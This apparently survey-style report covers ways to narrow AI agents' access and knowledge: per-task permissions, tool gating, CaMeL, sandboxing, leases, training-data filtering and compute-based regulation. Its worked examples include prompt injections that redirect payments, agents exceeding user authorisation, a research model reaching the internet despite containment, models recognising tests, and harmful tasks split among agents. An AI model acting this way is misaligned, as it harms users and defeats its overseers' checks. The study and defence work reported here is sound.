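A guideline called the Agents Rule of Two lets an agent have at most two of the three properties in one session. It widens the third property to cover any power to change things, as well as outside communication. The rule still permits fraud, because an agent that reads strangers' invoices and can pay them can send money to the wrong account without access to private data.

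### One invoice and five places to cut access

Suppose the user asks the office assistant to pay a €1,200 invoice that a printing firm has sent by email. Surapani and colleagues list five levels at which least privilege can apply, and the owner can cut the assistant's access at each one.

| Place | What the assistant gets for this payment | What the cut prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Mail search, the supplier register and payments, but no outgoing mail | Forwarding the mailbox to a stranger |
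| Permitted calls | Payment only once the assistant has found the invoice | A payment while it is still reading mail |
| Arguments | One payment of up to €1,200, to the account in the register | A payment to an account number planted in the email |
| Results | The supplier, the amount and the due date | Contact with other messages, private or hostile |
| Inheritance | A sub-agent that reads the invoice but can't pay it | A payment that a hijacked reader makes by itself |

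Cutting the results limits only what the agent can read. The other four cuts can limit what it reads, what it does, or both, depending on the tool. Hiding tools is the crudest of the four because every tool that stays visible keeps its full power. For example, the assistant needs the payment tool, and without a check on the tool's arguments it could pay anyone.

It is easy to forget that a sub-agent should inherit the limits of the agent that calls it. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only reading. One message contains a planted request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent but doesn't pass on the read-only limit. The sub-agent has valid credentials, so the payment system accepts the order, although no person authorised it.

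Where the owner puts a check also matters. The model may ignore a rule in the agent's prompt. A check close to the model can use a lot of information about the task but is easier to bypass, while a check close to the data is hard to bypass but often can confirm only that the login is valid. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of checks.

Even a full set of checks can miss powers that arise from combinations. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, points out that an agent may be unable to read a confidential file yet have the authority to approve another agent's access to it. A review that looks at one permission at a time will miss this, as well as anything the agent can infer from files it is allowed to read.

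### Computing permissions for each task

People can't request new permissions for every job, but an agent's task arrives as text, so software can use that text to choose which permissions to grant. Noyan tested this in September 2026. The agent gets a permission only if its department's role allows it, a small language model predicts from the task description that the task needs it, and no rule forbids combining it with another permission. The model has 355 million parameters and took about 14 minutes to train on 500 example tasks from an invented company.

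Noyan weighted 15 permissions from 1 to 3 points by risk, so an agent with all of them has 31 points of exposure. On 100 new tasks, role limits alone removed 27.9% of those points. Adding the small model raised this to 84.4%, leaving an average of 4.85 points per task. Only about half a point of that was access the task didn't need, so a more accurate predictor could remove little more. Finer permissions might remove more, because a single permission to read databases, for example, covers harmless records as well as sensitive ones.

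The 84.4% overstates the method's success because it counts every permission removed, including those the task required. In 23 of the 100 tasks, the agent lacked a permission it needed. Noyan had set a limit beforehand of under 10%, and no version met it while also being precise enough. Most of the excess permissions were for reading, and access to databases, email and the internal wiki made up 58% of the excess.

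The experiment used only legitimate tasks, so it measured exposure and not attacks prevented. An attacker who can influence the task description could also manipulate the small model into granting more access.

Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, find out what a task needs by experiment. They run an agent in a simulated environment, take a tool away, and see whether the agent still succeeds. In simplified form, the necessity of a tool t is

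$$N(t)=P(\text{success}\mid t\text{ available})-P(\text{success}\mid t\text{ removed}).$$

One task was to find the cause of a failed software release and file a bug report. Removing the tool for reading files in cloud storage cut the success rate from 93% to 5%. Agents also searched the logs with a command line in 31% of runs, but removing it made no noticeable difference because they could read copies of the logs elsewhere. An owner who set permissions based on past use would have kept the command line, which is one of the most dangerous tools an agent can have.

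Across 325 tasks, PRISM cut the average number of tools available to agents from 45.7 to 9.9. The success rate fell from 79.4% to 78.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Luo and colleagues then ran 486 prompt injections from AgentDojo, a widely used test with simulated banking, travel, messaging and office work. Agents with full access carried out at least one high-risk action in 58.2% of cases, compared with 6.1% for agents with PRISM's permissions. Most of the remaining failures occurred in tasks that required permission to make changes.

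These are the strongest results for any design here, but they come from 2024 models in simulations that return tidier data than real systems do. PRISM also has to be rerun when the agent's work changes, because it covers only the kinds of task it has already been run on.

### Showing a risky tool only when the next step needs it

If permissions are fixed at the start of a task, the assistant still has access to the payment tool while it reads its mail. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) recompute the list of visible tools at every step. Each tool has a description of what it requires, what it produces, how risky it is and which facts authorise its use. Software outside the model plans a route to the goal and shows the model only the tools for the next step. A risky tool appears only if its authorising facts are already on record. In the invoice example,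 the payment tool would stay hidden until a trusted step had recorded that the payment was confirmed.

The software chooses the route with the lowest score:

$$\text{score}=\text{number of steps}+\lambda\times\text{total risk}.$$

The software gives read-only tools a risk score of 0, reversible changes 1 and irreversible changes 4. At the default setting, λ = 2, deleting a file counts as much as eight extra steps, so the software selects a plan that avoids the deletion even if it is several steps longer.

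Iyer and Babu compared this with an earlier version that showed tools based on need but ignored risk. They ran 240 injection attempts on each of seven models. Every model made the attacker's risky call in 25% of attempts with the earlier version and in none with the new one. With the new version, all the models still completed every task that required a risky tool.

The result follows almost directly from the design, because a model can't call a tool that the software doesn't offer. The 25% is also an artefact of the design, because Iyer and Babu built a dangerous shortcut into 20 of their 80 test tasks and, where possible, forced the model to call one of the visible tools. The identical figure for seven very different models is therefore weak evidence of how often a real model would obey a planted instruction.

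In the most useful experiment, planted text could forge the authorising facts, and the rate went back to 25%. The gate is only as reliable as the source of those facts, so a stranger's email must never be able to record that a payment was confirmed. The gate also gives no protection once the payment tool is visible, because a false account number can still misdirect the payment.

### A temporary agent with less data

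AgentSandbox, a design proposed by Zhang and colleagues, limits an agent's data as well as its tools. A permanent agent keeps the user's profile, including card numbers and travel preferences, and never deals with the outside world. For each task, a filter called the data minimiser passes the data the task needs to a temporary agent, which exists only until the task is done. If a compromised hotel site asks for the user's social security number, the temporary agent can't reveal it, because it never received the number. Two other filters check incoming and outgoing messages.

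Zhang and colleagues ran AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The figures below are averages over its four kinds of work.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 83.8% | 58.8% |
| Repeating the user's request | 27.3% | 85.7% | 68.3% |
| Hiding unneeded tools | 8.9% | 71.2% | 60.1% |
| Halting when a detector finds an injection | 6.8% | 36.6% | 18.5% |
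| AgentSandbox | 4.3% | 82.0% | 65.0% |

The study's text gives the success rate of attacks without a defence as 58.84%, but its detailed results average 44.4%. The 58.84% figure is the share of tasks completed under attack, which the text probably reports as the attack success rate by mistake.

Giving the agent less data probably accounts for little of the drop to 4.3%. The data minimiser's instructions also have it choose the permitted tools and restrict their arguments. In one of the published examples, the user asked for their total spending in March 2022, and a note on one transaction contained a planted order to send money. The undefended agent sent $50. The agent in AgentSandbox read the same note and also tried to send the money, but the payment was blocked because its policy didn't permit the payment tool.

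The other rows of the table support this reading. Just hiding unneeded tools lowered the share of attacks that succeeded by 35 percentage points, compared with 40 for AgentSandbox. The main advantage of AgentSandbox's more elaborate design was that it completed 82% of tasks instead of 71%.

### Access that costs more the longer an agent holds it

The designs so far fix what the agent may have. Parkinson and colleagues proposed in October 2026 that an agent should instead start with very little and use a limited budget to get more. The owner sets a baseline that is always available, a wider range that the agent may request from, and a ceiling of combinations it may never have. Anything above the baseline is a lease that expires and, while it runs, draws on the budget, which slowly refills.

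The price rises as the agent gets closer to the lethal trifecta. Leaving out a surcharge for repeated requests, it is

$$\text{cost per minute}=\frac{\sum w}{1-\varphi},$$

where w is 1 for permission to read something, 3 to write and 9 to administer, and φ is the share of the three dangerous properties that the session already has. Suppose a coding assistant has read public comments, which anyone could have written. Reading the code of a public project then costs 1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5 units a minute. If it also wants to write to the project, it has two of the three properties, and the price is 4 / (1 − 2/3) = 12. All three together would cost an infinite amount, and the system refuses them outright.

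In a simulated task, an assistant that read the code first and held write access for only 6 minutes used 93 units. Requesting read and write access together for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. In a simulated attack, a planted instruction made the assistant collect private code and try twice to publish it, but the ceiling blocked both attempts. The assistant had gained access to eight private projects by the time the ninth required too many units. The owner then saw a single request for 22 private projects during a job that involved summarising comments.

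Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers as illustrations, and nobody has yet tested whether models respond to such prices. Leases also limit writing better than reading, because an assistant keeps what it has read in its context after its access ends. Parkinson and colleagues accept that their budget limits exposure rather than harm. They say that access whose misuse can't be undone should fall under the ceiling or need approval for each use.

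### Keeping the planner away from outside text

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, divides the reading between two models. For the invoice, it works like this:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the printing firm's latest invoice, extracts the amount and the account number, and pays.
2. An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
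3. When the program needs something from the invoice, a second model reads the text and returns the two values. This quarantined model has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may see it. Before the payment, a policy checks the labels and allows or refuses the call. In some cases it can ask the user, as TechSpot describes.

The invoice can't add a step to the plan, because the plan is complete before anyone opens the invoice. *SPA* (2026) describes a later system, ACE, which also hides the descriptions of installed tools from the planner, since an attacker could plant instructions in them too.

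A hostile invoice can still supply a false account number, and the labels are meant to catch that. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that isolating the reader may not stop an attacker from corrupting the data in a correctly chosen call. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the quarantined model takes a recipient's address from an untrusted email, and the address keeps its "untrusted" label wherever it goes. But the policy checks only the outgoing message's subject and body, so it allows a message with an untrusted address. For payments, the owner would have to write a stricter rule, such as requiring the account number to match the supplier register.

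*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses computer-checked proofs to establish what the split guarantees. In one case, no message carrying private notes gets out, whatever the quarantined model does. This is a much stronger guarantee than a low attack rate because it covers attacks nobody has thought of. But the paper also identifies gaps. If an attacker can see the contents of refused requests, the refusals can leak the notes. Labels that follow data but not the program's decisions are also insufficient for some plans. For example, if a program sends "yes" or "no" depending on a private note, the recipient learns something about the note even though neither word is private.

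*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure on AgentDojo than hiding tools or marking untrusted text, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, agents using CaMeL completed 77.1% of tasks, versus 79.4% for agents with full access.

Averages like these hide how much the loss of usefulness varies by task. Paying an invoice is easy to plan in advance, but "do what the client asks in her last email" isn't, because the plan depends on the email. Agents that operate a computer through its screen have the same difficulty at almost every step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) made the split work for browser tasks, where the planner has to write the whole plan before it sees any page. However, regaining enough usefulness took about as much engineering as building earlier agents of this kind. In *Design Patterns for Securing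 LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Willison quotes a paper saying that several related designs "explicitly prevent" agents "from solving arbitrary tasks".

CaMeL is the clearest case of protecting an agent by narrowing what it reads. The whole system reads as much as before, but the model that decides what to do receives none of the hostile text. Even here, the protection also depends on limiting actions, by giving no tools to the model that does read that text.

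### Wrongful denials and delay

Surapani and colleagues complain that the field has no agreed way to judge these mechanisms. They argue that researchers should measure wrongful denials, user burden and delay as well as attacks prevented, which few do consistently.

| Design | Wrongful denials | Delay or extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions per task (Noyan) | 23% of tasks lacked a needed permission | No direct measurement; probably under a second per task |
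| PRISM | A request for confirmation in 6.8% of sessions, not all of them wrongful | About 13 minutes of preparation |
| Late exposure of risky tools (Iyer and Babu) | None at the default setting | 17% more tokens |
| AgentSandbox | No separate count; 1.8 points fewer tasks completed | No measurement |
| Leases and budgets (Parkinson and colleagues) | No test | No test; in the simulation an unanswered request lapsed after 30 minutes |

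CaMeL adds a call to a second model whenever the plan needs something from untrusted text. Its policies can also delay a legitimate payment until the user confirms it.

The rate of wrongful denials depends heavily on how the restrictions are set up. When Iyer and Babu lowered their risk penalty to λ = 0.5, half of the tasks that required a risky tool failed, because the lower penalty made the software choose dangerous shortcuts, which the gate then refused. Noyan found that simple rules against combining permissions blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks in three departments when the rules applied to everything a role could do. In 56 of the 57 blocked tasks, the agent would never have used both permissions.

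The obvious remedy is to let the agent ask the user for permission, but people tire of being asked. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of their coding agent's permission requests. Some of those approvals were surely right, but a user who approves nearly everything offers little protection against the rare request that comes from an attacker. A design in which the agent asks seldom and shows several requests together therefore has a real advantage.

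Consulting the user may also help keep an agent within its authorisation. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) gave agents tasks in which they could exceed the user's authorisation, and they did so in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was 14.0% among agents that consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% among those that did not, but this may be because more cautious agents ask more. Agents also overstepped more often under harmless pressures (23.5%) than under malicious injections (17.6%). An owner who guards only against attackers will therefore miss many cases in which an agent oversteps without being attacked.

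### Narrower reading or narrower acting?

The experiments that measured attacks mostly show the effect of limiting what an agent can do. Iyer and Babu applied their gate only to tools that change something, so those limits account for their whole improvement from 25% to zero. Luo and colleagues removed both these and read-only tools, but in AgentDojo they counted only writing, sending and executing as high-risk, so an agent that read a private file and did nothing with it would have passed.

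Narrower reading may still be useful. In a test that counts harmful actions, most of the measured benefit will come from removing actions. Narrower reading should matter most where the owner can't remove the action, which is where PRISM's remaining failures were. An assistant that has to email customers needs an outside channel, so its owner can reduce the expected theft only by lowering the other factors in the formula. Letting it reach 100 customer files instead of 10,000 cuts v by 99% if the files are equally valuable. This limit helps much less if one of the 100 contains a login key.

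None of these studies directly measured the benefit of limiting an agent's access to private data. To do so, researchers would give the same model the same planted instructions and powers to act, vary only how much private data it could reach, and record the value of the data that leaked. Without such a test, the size of the benefit can only be calculated.

### Cutting off the internet

Sometimes an owner wants to isolate a whole environment, not just restrict one agent's tools. In August 2026, after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI began to rebuild the systems in which it trains and tests models. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company was separating riskier work from the internet, removing shared services that might be vulnerable and reducing standing privileges,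 which stay in place whether or not anyone needs them. It was also changing its networks so that a break-in at one point would not automatically give access to the rest.

Those measures did not prevent a further incident, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can also stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

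Cutting an agent's internet connection removes two parts of the lethal trifecta, because the internet is both a source of untrusted text and a way to send data out. It also limits both what the agent can read and what it can do, since opening a web page involves reading and acting, so no one could tell which limit provides the protection.

In training without internet access, stored copies of web pages can replace the live web for many exercises, just as BrowseComp-Plus replaced it with a fixed library for testing, but not for tasks that depend on current information or on real websites that respond. SecurityWeek reports that the August incident, together with signs that an upcoming model might reach OpenAI's "critical" level of hacking ability, led OpenAI to pause part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Those delays came from incidents and safety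 reviews, so they don't measure how much slower training is without the internet.

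## Can a better reasoner get around a narrow view?

A better reasoner can often work out a fact its owner has withheld, if that fact affects something it is allowed to read or something it learned in training. It can't work out a random password or give itself permission to make a payment. The designs in the previous section withhold both facts and powers. As models improve, withholding powers will remain effective for longer than withholding facts that can be inferred.

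### Personal traits from ordinary text

An office assistant that can't open the board's files might still infer from an invoice, two flights and a hiring freeze that the company is about to be sold. Experiments with personal information give an idea of how well models make such inferences. In one example from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), a commuter complains online about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". The comment names no city, but OpenAI's GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers often make that manoeuvre.

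Staab and colleagues gave nine models the same comments from 520 Reddit users and asked for traits such as age, income and location. Meta's Llama 2 got 51% right with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, whose count is a rough measure of a model's size) and 66% with 70 billion. GPT-4 got 85.5%, and since the comments were the same, the differences in accuracy came from the models.

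Removing the obvious clues helped less than one would hope. After a commercial tool deleted every place name it could find, along with names, dates and organisations, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to about 55%. The tool worked best where the writer had stated the trait outright, because redaction removes explicit statements but leaves hints that a good reasoner can use. Accuracy fell by 41 points on the traits the researchers rated easiest to infer, but by only 8 points on the hardest.

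A model can sometimes infer personal traits from permitted data that the person didn't provide. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) reports that a model shown only the adverts a person saw picked the right age bracket 41% of the time, twice the accuracy of always guessing the most common bracket. It named the person's preferred party 32% of the time, compared with 25% for human guessers.

These models are often wrong, and their mistakes have a pattern. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that six leading models misjudged writing that didn't fit the stereotype of its author's age. Formal prose usually comes from older writers, so a model that relies on this will do well on average but badly on a teenager who writes formally. For the 2023 figures, the right answers were the researchers' own judgements from reading the profiles. GPT-4's 85.5% therefore measures agreement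 with careful human readers, and the test couldn't detect anything those readers had missed.

### Naming the author

Late-2026 models can often also name the writer. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper described giving AI systems 125 words about a television series. Claude Opus 4.7 named Piper as the most likely author, while ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other writers.

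*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15,136 confidential peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been made public. Each model saw one review at a time, with no web access and no list of candidates.

| Model | Reviews attributed to the right person |
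|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 37.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% |

It would be a mistake to read this as a ranking of reasoning ability. The developers trained these models on different text, and Desai and colleagues ran two of them at high effort and three at medium. A separate experiment with Reddit comments comes closer to separating reasoning from knowledge. The researchers showed each model only a username, asked how well it knew that account, and then varied the effort it spent on naming the author of a comment. These are Fable 5.2's success rates:

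| How well the model said it knew the account | Low effort | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| A little | 8.0% | 18.0% | 38.2% |
| Moderately | 69.7% | 71.1% | 84.9% |
| Very well | 88.1% | 90.1% | 89.0% |

More reasoning helped most with accounts the model had rated as partly familiar, although there were only 19 of these. It made no real difference for very familiar accounts. For unfamiliar accounts, it had no effect below the maximum setting, and the 7.7% at that setting may come from accounts that were more familiar than the model's ratings indicated. This suggests that the extra reasoning mostly helped the model retrieve what it had learned in training.

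When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, its accuracy at identifying who wrote each review in a sample of 2,000 rose from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had kept their names off the list, so the highest possible score was 84%, and the model identified about nine in ten of the reviewers who were on it. Picking one name out of 3,672 takes just under 12 bits of information, which a page of prose can easily supply.

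Rewriting a text offers some protection. After Gemini 4 Argon paraphrased a smaller set of private reviews to disguise their style, its own accuracy and that of Opus 5.5 fell from about 41% to 15%. Obscurity protects people better, as Fable 5.2 named none of the ICML reviewers it rated as completely unfamiliar. An owner who strips the names from staff feedback before the office assistant reads it will probably still hide a colleague who has never published anything, but not one with a popular blog.

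### More text or more thought?

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how reasoning and information affect performance on a related task, matching two accounts that belong to the same person. In one experiment, they matched LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing names and links. In another, they split film fans' Reddit activity into two profiles and tried to rejoin them. The system could decline to guess, so the table shows the share of people it identified when it was cautious enough for 90% or 99% of its guesses to be right.

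| Task | Share of guesses correct | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 90% | 55.0% | 54.2% |
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 99% | 36.0% | 45.1% |
| Film discussions | 90% | 5.2% | 8.5% |
| Film discussions | 99% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

More effort helped when the evidence was thin or when a wrong guess carried a heavy penalty, but more text helped far more. At high effort and 90% precision, the system identified 3.1% of the film fans whose two profiles had only one film in common, and 48.1% of those with ten or more in common. That difference is 45 percentage points, while raising the effort added only 3.3. People who discuss many films probably also write more about each one, so the overlap in titles may not explain the whole gain.

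This is good evidence for narrowing an agent's view. Unlike deleting names, limiting how much the agent reads about each person removes hints as well as explicit statements. The protection isn't absolute, because one distinctive remark can identify someone, and Lermen and colleagues found that agents with web access could investigate a profile for $1 to $4. They argue that the models mostly use clues a skilled investigator would also notice, but such an investigation is now cheap enough to run on everybody.

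### Places from photographs

A photograph can reveal where it was taken about as readily as a comment can reveal who wrote it. For *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 525 ordinary outdoor photographs from around the world, excluding famous landmarks and anything that stated the location directly. Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7% of them within a kilometre of the right spot and 58.5% within 25 kilometres. GPT-5-mini placed 17.0% and 48.4% within the same distances. Both are small, cheap models, so the strongest current ones may well do better.

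General ability is only a rough guide to how well a model can locate a photo. The Decoder's *GeoVista brings open source AI geolocation to near parity with top commercial models* reports a 2025 comparison in which city-level accuracy was 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 72.7% for GeoVista (an open model with only 7 billion parameters) and 67.1% for GPT-5. Test design also affects the rankings. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that in most standard tests, more than half of the pictures came from photographers whose other work was in the reference data, so a system could do well by recognising the photographer. Once they removed this overlap, the specialised systems fell in the rankings and two general-purpose models took the top places. Earlier tests had therefore understated how much general models threaten privacy compared with specialised ones.

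Shi and colleagues also found a fairly effective defence. Climate, terrain and vegetation reveal the region, but the exact spot usually depends on a few small details. Their software changes those details so that they point to a different but plausible place. With this defence, the share of pictures that Gemini 3 Flash placed within a kilometre of the true location fell from 25.7% to 3.8%, and the altered pictures still looked much like the originals. Because the defence replaces true evidence with false evidence, it suits a holiday photograph better than a document the office assistant needs for its work.

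### Recognising a test

Safety testers also don't tell the model that it is being tested. If the model works this out, it may behave better than it would in real use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the ability to recognise tests rises with model size as a power law, so each tenfold increase in size multiplies it by about the same factor. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) disputes that there is one simple law, reporting that larger models within a family didn't always recognise tests better.

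The clues that models use to recognize a test seem to change more consistently as models get larger. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that small models relied mostly on the format of a prompt, such as a multiple-choice layout, while larger ones paid more attention to the situation the prompt describes. A tester can easily change a layout, but it is much harder to invent a company whose emails, files and crises are all believable.

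*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple statistical method, applied to the internal activity of six models, could tell test prompts from real ones better than chance. This doesn't prove that the models were thinking about being tested, because the two sets of prompts may have differed in other ways. The paper also mentions that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test.

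If test inputs came from exactly the same source as real ones, no amount of reasoning would let the model tell them apart. Testers can come close to this for routine work by replaying real tasks. They can't easily do it for the rare situations that worry them most, such as a chance to steal the payroll, because they have to stage those.

### Leaving facts out of training

The experiments on authorship suggest that developers can also narrow a model's view by keeping some facts out of its training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with text related to biological threats. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which software had removed about 8% to 9% of the documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

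The models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on questions about the filtered subject in the stricter of two formats, and they did as well as the other models on general knowledge. Other safeguards usually fail after a few hundred steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge, but the filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

That is a big improvement, though the earlier standard was low. Those 300 million tokens are less than a tenth of a percent of the 550 billion used in the original training, and the attack took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more, but they think finding enough good text would be harder.

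Filtering did not stop models from using facts in the prompt, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of the dangerous subject, made them fail even then. But none of the defences worked against further training combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it without the model. This argument is fair when a single page contains the answer, but weaker when the answer is scattered over many documents that an agent could find and combine.

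What a model is allowed to read therefore matters more when the model itself knows less. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a filtered model could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. Users would then need access to the database to get facts that anyone could have drawn out of an unfiltered model.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested whether filtering still works on larger models, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With individual tokens filtered, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents filtered, the fraction was about a thirtieth. Both gaps widened as the models grew. Larger filtered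 models still got better at medical text, but more slowly than unfiltered ones, so filtering delays this knowledge without capping it.

Later work tries to lengthen the delay. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained a model to be worse at medical text while it learned everything else. At 1 billion parameters, this model needed more than 20 times as much further training to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model made with filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls it an open question whether such results hold for models trained on biological data.

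These models are all tiny by current standards, and none could have worked out much of a missing science by reasoning. A frontier model might fill some gaps from neighbouring subjects, but it would have more trouble with experimental results, which usually can't be deduced.

### Many agents with narrow views

Several agents can also pool what they see. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents produced OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, in 88 hours, or about a hundred years of agent time. If each agent had read 100,000 different tokens, together they would have covered a billion, a thousand times what a large context window holds. Because the problem is public, this is evidence of how much work agents can combine, but not that they can evade restrictions.

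Studies of misuse look at harmful jobs that someone has split into harmless-looking parts. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) contains 253 harmful agent tasks. Its software divided each task into an average of six parts, with the aim that no part would contain everything that made the whole harmful. *Magnet* (2026) tested nine models in a similar way, and no single agent's context ever contained the complete objective.

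A narrow view can make an agent less safe, because an agent that can't see the purpose of its work can't refuse because of that purpose. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) found that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused a task, they almost always did so at the first step. In one example, Sonnet received a job as a series of small instructions, followed them, and ended up running a malicious program.

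Splitting a task doesn't always help the attacker much. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) had a weaker model plan the work and assemble the answers that a stronger model gave to innocent-looking questions. Compared with asking the stronger model directly, this helped only modestly on hacking questions but more on biology questions.

Pooling also has a limit, because it doesn't let agents open files that none of them could open alone. Six agents that can each open one department's files can together cover six departments, but not a seventh. They can still combine facts and powers that the owner meant to keep apart, so the owner has to set limits for the whole group, and someone has to watch what the group does. *Magnet* proposes tracking the capabilities a user accumulates over many sessions. Keeping the agents' views narrow may therefore require a monitor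 that can see much more than any one agent.

### A credential that nobody issued

But Noyan argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, no matter how well it reasons or evades oversight. The gatekeeper also doesn't have to be as clever as the agent. It uses the task description to decide which credentials to grant before the agent starts, so it never has to see through the agent's arguments.

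The claim holds well for random secrets. An agent that tried a trillion keys per second would need about five billion billion years, on average, to guess a 128-bit key. Better reasoning would not help, because nothing the agent can read is related to the key. But a good reasoner with access to the employee's mail might need only a few guesses to find a password built from a child's name and birth year.

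Better reasoning also can't replace authority that software outside the model enforces. The office assistant may know the supplier, the amount and the account number and still be unable to pay, because the bank's system requires a valid credential. In this respect, withholding authority is more durable than withholding facts, because an agent can infer a missing fact but can't make a payment just by inferring what the payment order should contain.

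Noyan names exceptions besides a manipulated task description. An attacker can wait for a task from a highly privileged user, or exploit a flaw in the system that runs the agent. Such exploits become more likely as models get better at open-ended hacking. An owner can promise never to issue a credential, but withholding it protects only as well as the software that checks for it.

People are another weak point, because an agent that lacks a permission can ask for it, and users who tire of being asked tend to say yes. The agent can also ask a colleague to do the job, as Claude Opus 4.5 did when it drafted a message for an employee to post. A more persuasive model would presumably succeed more often. Rules that no single user can waive would help, as would requiring a second person's approval for irreversible actions.

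The table sets out how well each kind of withholding is likely to last if the owner changes nothing else.

| What the owner withholds | As reasoning improves | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A random key or password | Stays withheld | A copy in a file the agent can read, or a person who hands it over |
| Authority to pay, delete or publish | Stays withheld while outside software enforces it | A software flaw, a planted task description or a persuaded colleague |
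| A figure that nothing else depends on, such as the hotel cap | Stays withheld | Someone who answers a question about it |
| Specialist knowledge, by filtering the training data | Stays partly withheld, on evidence from small models | Further training, or a prompt that supplies the facts |
| The author of a text | Leaks for people who have published a lot, and mostly holds for others | A list of candidates, or more text by the same person |
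| The place in a photograph | Leaks increasingly, unless someone alters the telling details | Small local clues |
| The fact that a situation is a test | Probably leaks increasingly, though not at a uniform rate | Any difference between the test and real work |
| The purpose of a job split among agents | Stays hidden from each agent if its part gives no hint | Not a safeguard, since whoever assembles the parts already knows the purpose |

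## Should safety rules limit intelligence or access?

Rules on access more directly address the harm that today's agents do, but they become less reliable as models get better at finding ways around them. This is the main argument for limiting the models' intelligence too. Most laws so far use the amount of training computation to decide which developers must publish safety plans and report incidents, and limit neither intelligence nor access. Rules about what an agent may read or do exist mainly as voluntary guidance.

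### Computation as a stand-in for ability

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, called FLOPs (floating-point operations). California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models above 10^26, counting any later fine-tuning. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of these laws caps computation, so a developer may exceed a threshold, but it then takes on extra duties.

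Training computation appeals to lawmakers as a basis for rules because developers can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can roughly check it. On chips that manage 400 trillion operations a second in practice, 10^26 operations would keep about 29,000 chips busy for 100 days, and a project of that size is hard to hide. But Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such laws assume bigger training runs are the path to better models, when companies were already turning to models that reason for longer during use.

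Training compute has since become a less accurate stand-in for capability. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

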